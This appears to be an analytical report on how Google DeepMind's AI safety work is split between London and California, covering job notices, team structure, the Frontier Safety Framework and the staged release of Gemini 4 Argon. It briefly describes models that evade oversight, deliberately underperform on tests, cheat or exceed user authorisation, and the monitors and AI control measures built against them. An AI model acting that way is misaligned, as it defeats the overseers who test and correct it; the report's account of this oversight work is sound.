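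Shah acknowledged in 2025 that not everyone at Google with a say in these matters took AGI safety seriously, and that the bureaucracy sometimes tried to block things for silly reasons. When the matter was important, the team took it to more senior people. He didn't name them, but Dragan and Legg are obvious candidates. ASAT also advises "executive leadership on safety", according to the Google DeepMind job notice *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, although a nearly identical version omits that sentence.

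If Dragan and Shah work in different places, naming one city as the home of AGI safety research would be misleading. Suppose she works in California and he works in London. A researcher in London could start an experiment on debate with Shah's approval, without needing anyone in California to agree. But if the organisation could hire ten more engineers and had to assign them to either ASAT or Gemini Safety, that decision would probably be made in California. If Dragan and Shah both work in California, someone there would have a large say in the agenda even if every other researcher were in London.

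Shah's estimate cannot show which of these is closer to the truth, because it does not include where he or anyone else works, and the other half of the influence could lie with colleagues in any office. It is also one person's impression of his own influence, which even an impartial observer would find hard to measure. When Shah and a colleague already agree that a project is worthwhile, it is unclear whose view "drove" the choice. The estimate covers only ASAT, so it leaves out Gemini Safety and decisions about whether to release a model.

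It is also nearly two years old. Since then Orr has left, Frontier Safety has spread across the company, and ASAT has put more of its effort into changing Gemini. Shah may still have as much influence over what his team tries, but more of its projects now need the cooperation of Gemini's developers.

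## Where safety researchers are hired and work

Google DeepMind seldom reveals where individual safety researchers work, so its job notices are the best public record of how its safety teams spread beyond London. In 2022, every vacancy on its two alignment teams was in London, and applicants from abroad had to be willing to move there. By February 2025, ASAT was offering most of its jobs in San Francisco, Mountain View or London, and possibly New York. Gemini Safety was also open to hiring in Zurich.

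### From one office to several

DeepMind's job notices for *Senior Research Engineer, Alignment* and *Research Scientist Intern 2023 (Safety)* both list London as the location. The first is undated but probably predates the merger, because it uses the company's old name. Google DeepMind's notice for *Research Engineer, Safety*, which closed in June 2023, lists no office.

In spring 2024, Google DeepMind was recruiting in London for an AGI Safety Manager, who would be the first operational hire to support its AGI Safety Council. The council is an internal body that analyses AGI risk and recommends safety measures, and Google DeepMind wanted the manager to help work out how it should operate. This is decent evidence that some of the council's work was done in London at the time. It doesn't show where the council's members worked, and it is more than two years old.

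In February 2025, Google DeepMind recruited for both ASAT and Gemini Safety. Its job listing, *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment*, required applicants to state which locations would suit them from London, Zurich, New York, Mountain View and San Francisco. The company also offered help with immigration and relocation, naming only Mountain View as a destination.

Google DeepMind kept recruiting in London and California in 2026. In April, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) advertised a London job building defences against misuse, such as requests for help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In June, the company advertised the same title in San Francisco and Mountain View. *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) offered a job in San Francisco or London with a part of ASAT that builds monitors for the AI systems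 Google uses internally, in case they pursue unintended goals. Outside ASAT, *Research Engineer, Responsibility Engineering, DeepMind* (2026) advertised a London job for someone with eight years' experience.

| Date of notice | Team or job | Offices |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams | London |
| Undated, probably before April 2023 | Senior research engineer, Alignment | London |
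| 2023 | Safety internship | London |
| June 2023 | Research engineer, Safety | Not stated |
| May 2024 | AGI Safety Manager | London |
| February 2025 | ASAT | San Francisco, Mountain View, London, perhaps New York |
| February 2025 | Gemini Safety | The same offices and Zurich |
| 7 April 2026 | Frontier Safety Mitigations | London |
| 19 April 2026 | Frontier Safety Loss of Control | San Francisco or London |
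| By May 2026 | Research scientist, Gemini Safety | Mountain View |
| 18 May 2026 | Responsibility Engineering | London |
| 8 June 2026 | Senior staff research scientist, Gemini Safety | Mountain View or London |
| 10 June 2026 | Senior staff research scientist, Gemini Safety | Mountain View |
| 18 June 2026 | Frontier Safety Mitigations | San Francisco or Mountain View |
| 22 July 2026 | ASAT | San Francisco, Mountain View or New York |
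| 23 July 2026 | ASAT | London |
| 2026, day not known | Frontier Safety Risk Assessment | San Francisco, London or New York |

In July 2026, Google DeepMind advertised nearly the same ASAT job in two countries, posting the American notice a day before the London one. Both notices list, almost word for word, the same four responsibilities and the same five research areas in which the team most wanted help. ASAT evidently did not divide its research by type between London and California.

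Only the London notice mentions ASAT advising executives, probably because the American notice has a general paragraph about software engineers at Google in place of the whole description of ASAT. The difference therefore may not mean that the advisers are in London.

ASAT's hiring process also suggests that its subteams are not tied to a country. In July 2026, applicants had to choose between an American and a British form at the start, and were matched with a subteam only in the last interviews. Farquhar and Shah wrote that the team was flexible about location but that most people would be most productive in San Francisco or London.

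ASAT's job notices did not mention Mountain View, where Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the work on Gemini, moved in 2025. Mountain View is more than 30 miles from San Francisco. Google DeepMind advertised for a Gemini Safety research scientist in Mountain View in the first half of 2026. On 8 June it offered a senior Gemini Safety post there or in London, and two days later it listed the same title for Mountain View alone. These may have been two vacancies, or one that lost its London option. The people who train Gemini to behave safely are more likely to work near its developers, while ASAT's Californian recruits may be an hour's drive from them.

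This evidence shows where Google was willing to employ safety researchers, but not how many it hired in each place. If ASAT advertises ten jobs in San Francisco and London, all ten recruits could end up in London. The number of hires may also be small, as Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, according to a summary of Shah's interview with Wiblin.

The notices give even less information about authority. Neither notice from July 2026 names the manager, so someone who accepts a job in San Francisco may answer to a manager in London, or the other way round. The notices do show that Google does this research outside London as well, as it has since February 2025 at the latest.

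Google DeepMind's careers page lists ten locations, including Paris, Tokyo and Bangalore, but its job notices for safety roles from 2025 and 2026 list only London, the San Francisco Bay Area, New York and Zurich. The laboratory describes its choice of offices as an "intentional location strategy" but has never explained why it chose these four for safety work.

### How a team can double without revealing where

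By its own account, ASAT grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in 2024 up to August. The second percentage applies to the larger team that existed after the first, so the two multiply:

1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90

The team nearly doubled, growing by a factor of 1.90, in the roughly twenty months from the start of 2023 to August 2024. By then it had 30 to 50 members, depending on who was counted. This implies that it had about 16 to 26 at the start of 2023, which fits a member's estimate of 20 to 25 for the two alignment teams in 2022. The match is only rough because the team calculated its growth using one definition of membership, which a member called arbitrary, while the range of 30 to 50 allows for several.

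The growth figures don't show where the team's members work. Suppose the team began with 20 people, all in London, and grew by 90 percent to 38. The 18 newcomers could all have joined in London, leaving California with nobody, or all in California, making the split 20 to 18. Because the figures measure net growth, it's also possible that five Londoners left and 23 people joined in California, giving California a majority of 23 to 15. Team members moving from London to California wouldn't change the growth figure either.

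The earliest known notice offering ASAT jobs in California appeared in February 2025, after the doubling, so many of the newcomers may have started in London. But the merger had put Google Brain's researchers in the same laboratory, and any of them could have transferred to ASAT without a public notice.

The figures also provide little information about the team today. Shah and Farquhar gave no headcount in their July 2026 summary, and most of the notices that mention California are from after August 2024. Even if nearly all of the team was in London then, two years of recruitment in both countries could have changed the balance considerably.

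### The subteams and their leads

The locations of subteam leads might be a reasonable substitute if those of most researchers are unknown. A lead decides which experiments to run first and speaks for the group when managers divide up staff and computing power. But ASAT rarely names its leads. In its July 2026 summary, it identifies only one, Neel Nanda, and does not say where he works.

| Subteam in 2026 | Its work | Named lead and base | Offices in 2026 notices |
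|---|---|---|---|
| Language Model Interpretability | Studying a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour | Neel Nanda, base not stated | San Francisco, Mountain View, New York, London |
| Amplified Oversight | Helping people supervise systems more capable than themselves | None named | San Francisco, Mountain View, New York, London |
| Deep Alignment | Finding training methods for Gemini that should carry over to future systems | None named | San Francisco, Mountain View, New York, London |
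| Agent Control and Monitorability | Watching AI agents and keeping their reasoning readable | None named | San Francisco, Mountain View, New York, London |
| Alignment Evaluations | Testing whether models would sabotage or deceive | None named | San Francisco, Mountain View, New York, London |
| Frontier Safety Risk Assessment | Measuring dangerous capabilities and whether safeguards are adequate | None named | San Francisco, London, New York |
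| Causal Alignment | Working out what experiments can reveal about a system's beliefs and goals | None named | No notice known |

The first five rows are based on the July notices, which list the areas of research but do not always use the subteams' exact titles. For example, "alignment stress testing" in the notices seems close to the work of Alignment Evaluations. The Loss of Control group that advertised in April does much the same work as Agent Control.

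Risk Assessment matters most to the question of where decisions come from, because its results inform judgements about whether a model is dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* describes a team that measures what the newest models can do, looks for kinds of harm that nobody has yet listed, and checks whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. Testing can take a lot of computing power and staff time, so the team also has to choose the most useful measurements. Whoever makes that choice influences what senior executives learn about a model. The listing on Effective Altruism's job board offers work in San Francisco, London or New York, so Google does not require even this work to be done in one city.

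Staff also may not have worked in the same place as their lead. When Arthur Conmy set up his applied interpretability group in 2025, he expected it to start with himself and one recruit, who would formally report to Nanda. The general job notice allowed a choice of several offices, so even in a group of two, the researchers could have worked in one country and the formal manager in another.

### Thirty authors and no cities

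A large paper offers another way to check, since it names many of the people doing the work. The obvious choice is the April 2025 technical safety plan by Shah and colleagues, with its 30 authors. Neither the byline nor the team's later notices and summary give any of these people a city, so the count from those documents is:

| Stated base | Number of authors |
|---|---|
| London | 0 |
| California | 0 |
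| Anywhere else | 0 |
| Unknown | 30 |

Some of the authors probably name a city on a personal website or professional profile, but these pages often have no date, and people don't always update them when they move. A count based on them would mix current locations with old ones.

The authors' careers are a poor basis for guessing which office they work in. At least five of the 30 worked for DeepMind before the merger: Shah, Legg, Viktoriya Krakovna, Vladimir Mikulik and Allan Dafoe. Dragan holds a post at Berkeley. Counting by these connections would put London ahead by five to one, but it would leave 24 authors unplaced, and the six it includes were chosen because they are well known. Kavukcuoglu's move to Mountain View also shows that an old connection to London is weak evidence of a current one.

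If all 30 addresses were public and 25 were in London, that would be good evidence that most of the thinking behind the plan happened in London. It would not show who decides whether Google carries out the plan, because a byline lists an engineer who ran one experiment in the same way as a department head who can move staff between projects.

### Who has left

At least four safety researchers left in 2025 and 2026, and the public record doesn't show which office any of them worked in when they left.

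| Person | Role | Departure | Office on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mikulik | Led interpretability in London before the merger | At Anthropic by July 2025 | Not known |
| Dave Orr | Director of engineering and member of ASAT's leadership team | At Anthropic by September 2025 | Not known |
| Josh Engels | Member of the AGI safety team | Reported in September 2026 | Not known |
| Bilal Chughtai | Researcher who worked on interpretability | Reported in September 2026 | Not known |

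Mikulik and Orr were more senior, but their departures attracted little notice. Engels and Chughtai, who are not known to have led a subteam, left with public warnings. Engels thought AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reported that both men had resigned after raising concerns about safety and the pace of development, and that Chughtai feared AI was advancing faster than research on aligning it. Both had worked with Nanda, Conmy and four others to write *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out the interpretability team's approach.

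The warnings came as several researchers at AI companies were speaking out. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) described a former employee of the laboratory as the latest to do so. The warnings are evidence that some people close to the research thought the danger was growing too quickly, but they don't show which office set the pace of AI development. Engels and Chughtai could have had the same worry in London or San Francisco, about a decision made in either city.

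A researcher's next employer is weak evidence of where they lived while at Google DeepMind. Mikulik and Orr both went to Anthropic, which has its headquarters in San Francisco but also has an office in London, and people change countries for jobs.

We would need to know where both the departing researcher and the replacement worked to judge how a departure affects an office. Under the July 2026 notices, ASAT could fill a vacancy for an interpretability researcher in London, California or New York. If a researcher leaves London and the best candidate prefers San Francisco, the job moves there without an announced change of policy.

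## How Google decides whether a frontier model is safe to release

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets out the company's rules for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release. The first version appeared in May 2024 and made Google DeepMind the third frontier developer to adopt such a policy, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack. New versions followed in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* v3.1 (Google, 2026), covers only the most serious dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Google has separate policies for child safety, sexual content, medical information and other everyday risks (Google, 2026).

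The framework describes fairly fully what Google tests and which safeguards it adds. It is much vaguer about who makes the final decision, which matters most for judging London's role.

### The capabilities Google tests for

Google's staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Google calls that minimum a critical capability level. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

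| Risk | Critical capability level | Tracked capability level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low or medium resources enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale | Helps the same people enough to create a material risk of significant harm | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale | None | 2+ |
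| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm a reasonable expectation | None | 2+ |
| Faster AI research | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | None | 3 |
| Automated AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | None | 4 |
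| Loss of human control | None | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | No fixed level |

For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google measures a model's additional harm relative to a world without generative AI. A model can therefore reach a critical level even if a rival's model already offers the same help. Google considers rivals' models later, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

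The security levels come from a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, devised for protecting a model's weights from theft. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards Google trained into the model. Google added Level 2+ to the scale, with extra protection against insiders and well-funded groups other than governments. Google can accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models to the same level.

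The list of risks in Google's framework has changed with each version. Version 1.0 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research (Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*). Version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). By November 2025 the framework also covered harmful manipulation and had an exploratory approach to misalignment (Google, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). Version 3.1 combined misalignment with AI research, because a model that can do such research could make several other risks worse.

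### When Google runs the tests

Google fully assesses each new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. A model generally counts as new if it comes from a new foundational training run, the long and expensive first stage of training. Anything Google builds from the same run is a version of the same model.

When a new version finishes post-training, staff check whether it is materially more capable, using evidence such as its size and general benchmark scores. They repeat the full assessment only if the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for considering the model acceptable. Google can also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a small group of trusted testers. The reviewers must then accept the remaining risk, assuming that the model might have reached one of the dangerous levels.

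Most of the evidence comes from "early warning evaluations", which test for particular dangerous skills. The testers try to give the model suitable tools and extra computing time, because a determined attacker would do the same. A low score is weak evidence that the model lacks a skill if the testers didn't seriously try to get a high one.

Google is less cautious about the use of Gemini for AI research. It doubts that outsiders will try harder at this than its own staff, so for the two research levels it can also rely on records of how quickly its own work is advancing. This is reasonable up to a point, but it makes the assessment depend on internal data that outsiders can't easily check.

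An alert threshold is a warning line set slightly below a critical level. Google needs one because it tests at intervals, and a model could pass the critical level between two assessments. As a hypothetical example, if the critical level were completing 60 of 100 simulated cyberattacks, and models had recently gained about 15 between assessments, Google should set the alert at 45 or lower, because a model that completes 45 today might complete 60 by the next assessment. Google's actual thresholds can also draw on experts' judgement, so a single score need not decide whether a model has reached one.

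Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google judged that the model was still below the critical level, but responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the same threshold in February 2026, and Google again judged that the model was below the critical level.

### From an alert to a safety case

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff estimate how close it is to the critical level, consult experts and write a response plan. Most plans involve adding safeguards. But if the staff conclude that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, they may raise the threshold instead. This can be reasonable, because a test may turn out to be easier than the real task it was meant to represent. Google therefore has to investigate an alert but doesn't necessarily have to add a safeguard.

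A model that reaches a critical or tracked level goes through a longer process, in which Google builds safeguards, tries to break them, improves them and estimates the risk that remains. Against misuse, Google can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations, suspend accounts, verify users' identities and pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Against a model that might act on its own aims, Google can restrict what the model can do, audit it and have a person investigate suspicious behaviour.

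When a model reaches a critical level, Google must also prepare a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. The argument has to be clear enough for someone else to assess. In a case about cyberattacks, for example, staff might show that skilled testers rarely got past the model's refusals, that monitoring caught most of the attempts that succeeded, and that only vetted customers could use the most dangerous functions. A reviewer could then ask how skilled the testers were, or what would happen if someone stole a vetted customer's account.

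Google also considers other factors, including how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what competitors already offer. The last factor is the most debatable. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, attackers gain little from Gemini, so withholding it would prevent little harm and deprive everyone else of its benefits. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them. Each additional model also gives attackers another set of safeguards to try, so the added risk may be small but not zero.

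Google does not list competitors' models among its considerations for AI research and misalignment. This makes sense, because a misaligned system inside Google is no less dangerous if another company also has one.

For misuse risks, Google must have the safeguards in place before it releases a model outside the company, but it may continue to develop the model and use it internally without them. For AI research and misalignment risks, Google must also have them in place before high-risk internal uses, such as building its security systems or automating AI research. Neither rule requires Google to stop training a model that has reached a critical level, although it must adequately protect the model's weights.

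After a release, Google watches for incidents and may revise the safety case. It sends any material revision back to the reviewers. If a model at a critical level posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google would "aim to share" relevant information with governments. Google DeepMind (2025) had also promised this when it announced version 2.0. Under this wording, Google decides whether the risk qualifies and what to disclose.

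### Who has to approve a release

Under version 3.1, Google can release a model that has reached a critical or tracked level only after "the appropriate governance function" decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework does not identify this body. Its single paragraph on governance describes legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate disagreements, but names no committee, chair or office. The Substack analysis calls the framework an improvement overall but its governance section thin, and criticises Google for relying on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

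Who reviews a model matters because the standard is flexible. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis and that it tries to balance safety with innovation. It sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Two careful reviewers could read the same safety case and disagree about whether to release the model.

Version 2.0 was more specific. It required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve the response plan when a Google model reached an alert threshold. It gave three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Safety Compliance Council. The list used "and/or", so approval from one council might have been enough. The AGI Safety Council also had to periodically review how Google was carrying out the framework.

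Version 2.0 was already vague about who gave final approval. It required an appropriate corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before Google made a model generally available. Version 3.1 is stricter in one respect, since it requires approval for every outside release of a model that has reached a critical or tracked level, including a release to a few trusted testers. It also requires review of high-risk internal uses.

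| Body | Chair in April 2025 | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | Analysed AGI risk and recommended safety measures; under version 2.0, could approve response plans |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Reviewed research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles, and advised teams; under version 2.0, could approve response plans |
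| Google Trust & Safety Compliance Council | Not named in the framework | Under version 2.0, could approve response plans |

Google DeepMind identified the chairs when it described its councils in April 2025, alongside its technical safety plan. Both councils sound mainly advisory in that description. The AGI Safety Council makes recommendations, while the Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates work and advises the teams doing it. Version 2.0 gave them something closer to a veto over the response to an alert, but not explicitly over the release of a model. A council could presumably have delayed a release by refusing to approve a response plan, at least if no other body would approve it instead.

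Google DeepMind's description gives no city for any of the chairs. But Legg and Ibrahim came from the London company, and the laboratory advertised in London in 2024 for the AGI Safety Council's manager. This suggests London had considerable influence over the two councils when Google wrote version 2.0. The Trust & Safety Compliance Council, by contrast, belonged to Google as a whole and not to the laboratory.

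The list of chairs predates the reorganisations of August and September 2026 by more than a year, so it can't establish who leads the councils now. King's position was probably the most at risk, because she was Google DeepMind's senior director of responsibility in April 2025 and Google assigned the AI responsibility team to global affairs in September 2026. But a chair can stay on a council after changing managers, and a council can continue under a new chair.

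The framework no longer names the councils. Google may have taken power away from them, or its lawyers may simply have preferred wording that would remain accurate after a reorganisation. Under version 2.0, an outsider could at least have asked whether the AGI Safety Council had approved a particular response plan. Either way, version 3.1 would allow Google to transfer the approval of releases from a committee in London to an executive in Mountain View without changing the policy's text.

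### A policy for the whole of Google

Rohin Shah, who leads ASAT's research, said in 2025 that the framework was a Google policy and needed wide agreement. A quick approval from Hassabis and Legg would not have been enough. His remark suggests that safety staff in London drafted the rules and the wider company decided whether to adopt them.

ASAT, which grew out of the London alignment teams, developed the Frontier Safety Framework through its Frontier Safety group. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the first version. Dafoe had led governance work at the London company, while Dragan had come from Berkeley. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version. The framework therefore has strong roots in London, but people with other backgrounds publicly backed it from the start, and the bylines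 don't show who wrote the text or in which office.

There is better evidence for the second half. Version 2.0 named a Google-wide council among the bodies that could approve a response plan, and version 3.1 requires legal and compliance reviews as well as safety reviews. A rule that can delay Gemini also affects Search, Google's office software, its phones and its cloud customers, so it would be strange if the laboratory could impose one without consulting those divisions. Shah did not name the executives whose agreement the drafters needed, but many of them were probably in California.

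This weakened London's authority long before August 2026. In 2022, DeepMind's own executives in London would have settled any dispute over publishing Chinchilla. Hassabis's promotion in 2023 put him in charge of a much larger laboratory, but it also made his decisions matter to more executives. By the time Google adopted the framework, he and Legg could not settle the safety rules for the laboratory's most important product by themselves.

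Wide agreement helps safety because a single executive will find it harder to repeal a rule that many divisions have accepted. But each additional division may also object, and the easiest way to satisfy an objection is often to soften the language. The framework contains a good deal of soft language. Google "may" run tests more often, considers outside experts "as needed", and can accept weaker security than it recommends. Some of this flexibility is sensible because the tests are still unreliable, but readers can't tell from the published text which phrases reflect scientific doubt and which were softened to win agreement.

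Shah's remark also concerned the adoption of a policy, which is different from deciding about one model. A company needs broad agreement to bind all its divisions to a rule, but the head of a laboratory may be able to hold back a model without asking anyone. Hassabis may have been unable to approve the framework quickly but still able to refuse a release, unless Pichai overruled him. His successor in the day-to-day job may have the same power. The remark is therefore good evidence that London never controlled Google's general safety rules alone, but it is little evidence of who could have stopped Gemini 3 Pro.

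### The release of Gemini 4 Argon

For example, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but at first withheld it from the public (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Digital Journal, 2026). The first users, trusted cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program, received a version without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use around the world.

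The case for giving defenders early access is that a model that can find such flaws will also help attackers. If defenders get it first, they can repair some flaws before attackers start looking. Defenders need a version that doesn't refuse to discuss attacks, so Google has to rely on choosing trustworthy users. This can work for a small group, but a single careless or dishonest member could do a lot of damage with an unrestricted model.

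Thirteen days later, on 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that everyone could use the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the same date for the model card, a short summary of how Google built and tested Argon. The much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and against the tracked levels for weapons and loss of control.

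Independent outside testers evaluated Argon in all three areas of misuse. In the weapons tests, Google also checked whether the model could tell it was being tested and whether it deliberately did badly. Without such a check, a model that hid its abilities could appear safely below a threshold. An alignment assessment covered cheating, exploiting gaps in instructions, and doing more than a user had authorised.

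Google found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

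This finding is directly relevant to the critical level for faster AI research, because a model reaches that level only if it has substantially sped up progress. A model that writes most of the code does not meet that condition if coding was never the main obstacle. If programming takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes four fifths as long as before.

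Koray Kavukcuoglu gave a rather different impression a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have had newer models in mind, or a looser definition than the framework's. AI could also be contributing a great deal to steady progress that would otherwise have slowed. Still, the laboratory's head and its safety report differ enough in emphasis that outsiders might want to see the internal data.

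For the public release, Google trained safe behaviour into the model, added safeguards that operate while the model runs, and monitored accounts after the launch. It also used AI control, measures meant to limit the damage even if a model is trying to get around its supervisors. Google tested how well its misuse safeguards covered dangerous requests about cyberattacks and weapons, and how well they resisted users who tried to trick the model. The emphasis on these two areas suggests that Google worried more about them than about manipulation, but it does not by itself show that Argon had reached a critical level in either.

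Argon's staged release is one of the clearest cases of safety concerns changing Google's timetable. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed two dates earlier in the year without any report of a safety problem, but with Argon, Google announced a restriction and cited safety as the reason. The public waited less than two extra weeks, so the case is weak evidence of how Google would act if caution meant a delay of several months.

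| Step | People or teams involved | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | ASAT's Frontier Safety group, with agreement from across Google | Strong roots in London; adoption probably involved California |
| Testing dangerous capabilities | Frontier Safety, other Google teams and outside testers | Probably both, since 2026 job notices for risk assessment offered London, San Francisco or New York |
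| Building safeguards | Frontier Safety, Gemini Safety and other Google teams | Probably both, since 2026 job notices for such work offered London and California |
| Accepting the remaining risk | An "appropriate governance function" | Not stated in the framework |
| Announcing the public release | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Probably California, since he moved to Mountain View in 2025 |

Most of the locations in the table are inferred from where Google recruits, and they don't show who worked on Argon. This evidence suggests that people in both London and California probably influenced what the reviewers knew about the model. It doesn't show where the reviewers were when they accepted the risk, or whether any of them had the authority to refuse.

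Kavukcuoglu announced the release, and Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the approach to safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Raluca Ada Popa is a computer security specialist who, like Dragan, has been a professor at Berkeley. Their prominence shows how far the public leadership of Gemini's safety work has changed since London researchers were its best-known figures. But companies choose authors for announcements partly because they explain things well, and the bylines don't show who approved the release.

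Google soon had to make more decisions of this kind. On 28 October, fifteen days after Argon's general release, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a successor as Google's strongest model, with particular strengths in cybersecurity and long tasks. Three weeks later, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model that offered coding and analysis at a lower cost.

Under the framework, the testing Carbon needed depends on how Google built it. If it came from a new foundational training run, it needed a full assessment before its first general release. If it shared a run with Argon, Google could treat it as another version and repeat the assessment only if its new abilities might undermine the earlier conclusions. A marked improvement in cybersecurity would be a strong reason to repeat it, since the framework is meant to detect that ability.

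Frequent releases also make alert thresholds harder to set. The safety margin has to cover any progress before the next assessment, and a margin based on last year's progress may be too small if models are now improving faster. Google lets its staff test more often or lower the threshold to account for this. Both options take up testers' time, and they would also have to write response plans for more models if the threshold were lower.

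## The responsibility team and its move to global affairs

Google DeepMind's AI responsibility team has about 90 people, who test models for serious risks and study how chatbots affect their users. In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move the team in early September to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff objected, partly because they expected to see less of Gemini's development.

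### The team's work

The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It also studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects, according to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, in which the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech summarizes the Journal's report.

The main worry in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) testing is that a model might give a would-be attacker knowledge they lack. Google DeepMind's October 2025 job notice, *Research Engineer, CBRN*, describes an engineer who designs tests for this, runs them before the release of new models, helps reduce any risks and explains the results to decision-makers.

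In July 2026 the laboratory also sought a virologist with 15 years' experience of dangerous pathogens in national security, defence or biosecurity. According to Google DeepMind's *Principal Virologist, Responsible Development and Innovation, DeepMind*, the virologist would run advanced biology tests and help ensure that safeguards did not obstruct legitimate science. This balance is difficult because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may both ask how a virus enters a cell. Responsible Development and Innovation is probably part of the responsibility team, since it does the same kind of testing, but no published account of the move confirms this.

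Less is public about the psychological research. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, lists relationships and the mental wellbeing of AI users among the company's research priorities. This work probably needs different resources from CBRN testing. A virologist can learn something useful by testing an unfinished model for a few days, but a user's dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop. Researchers studying it need volunteers or records of real use, and they need permission to publish findings that may embarrass the company.

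### How the results reach Gemini

The virologist was to work with engineers to build biosecurity into the model's development, and to summarize technical findings for senior executives and policy leaders. Test findings could then lead engineers to change the model or influence the decision whether to release it.

Other staff assess effects on society. Google DeepMind's *Research Strategist, Emerging Impacts Team, DeepMind* (2026) describes a job that involves reviewing projects for ethical and safety problems, talking to model teams early, and frequently presenting assessments to the Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks the laboratory's work against Google's AI principles. It is unclear whether the Emerging Impacts Team was among the teams Google planned to move.

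In a February 2026 report, Google disclosed that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. The Frontier Safety Framework that Google published two months later refers less specifically to an "appropriate governance function," which may not be the same body. The February report does not name the forum's members or explain how test results reach them, such as whether a CBRN tester presents the findings in person or a colleague summarizes them in one line. Products built with the models go through separate reviews.

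Research on how chatbots influence users can also change what Google tests for in later models. In 2025 Google added harmful manipulation to the Frontier Safety Framework, drawing on its earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people, and then assessed Gemini 3 for it. Google has not said whether the responsibility team did that research.

### The transfers of 2022 and 2024

Google had moved its responsibility staff several times before. It set up a team called Responsible Innovation in 2018, after protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. The team reviewed projects against the company's AI principles.

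Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gives the example of a review of Imagen and Parti, two Google systems that made pictures from written descriptions. The reviewers saw that people could use them to make deepfakes, violent images and demeaning stereotypes, so Google blocked all pictures of people in the first tests, even for its own staff. The testers were disappointed, especially since other companies' systems allowed such pictures. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces to test whether an existing program could recognise photorealistic ones. It could, so Google began to allow pictures of people without photorealistic faces. It still did not release Imagen to the public then, in part because the system tended to show people with lighter skin and to match jobs to gender stereotypes.

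The reviewers first proposed a ban, and the researchers had to run an experiment to find a less restrictive option. An ethics team with no access to the people building the system would have had to choose between the ban and no restrictions.

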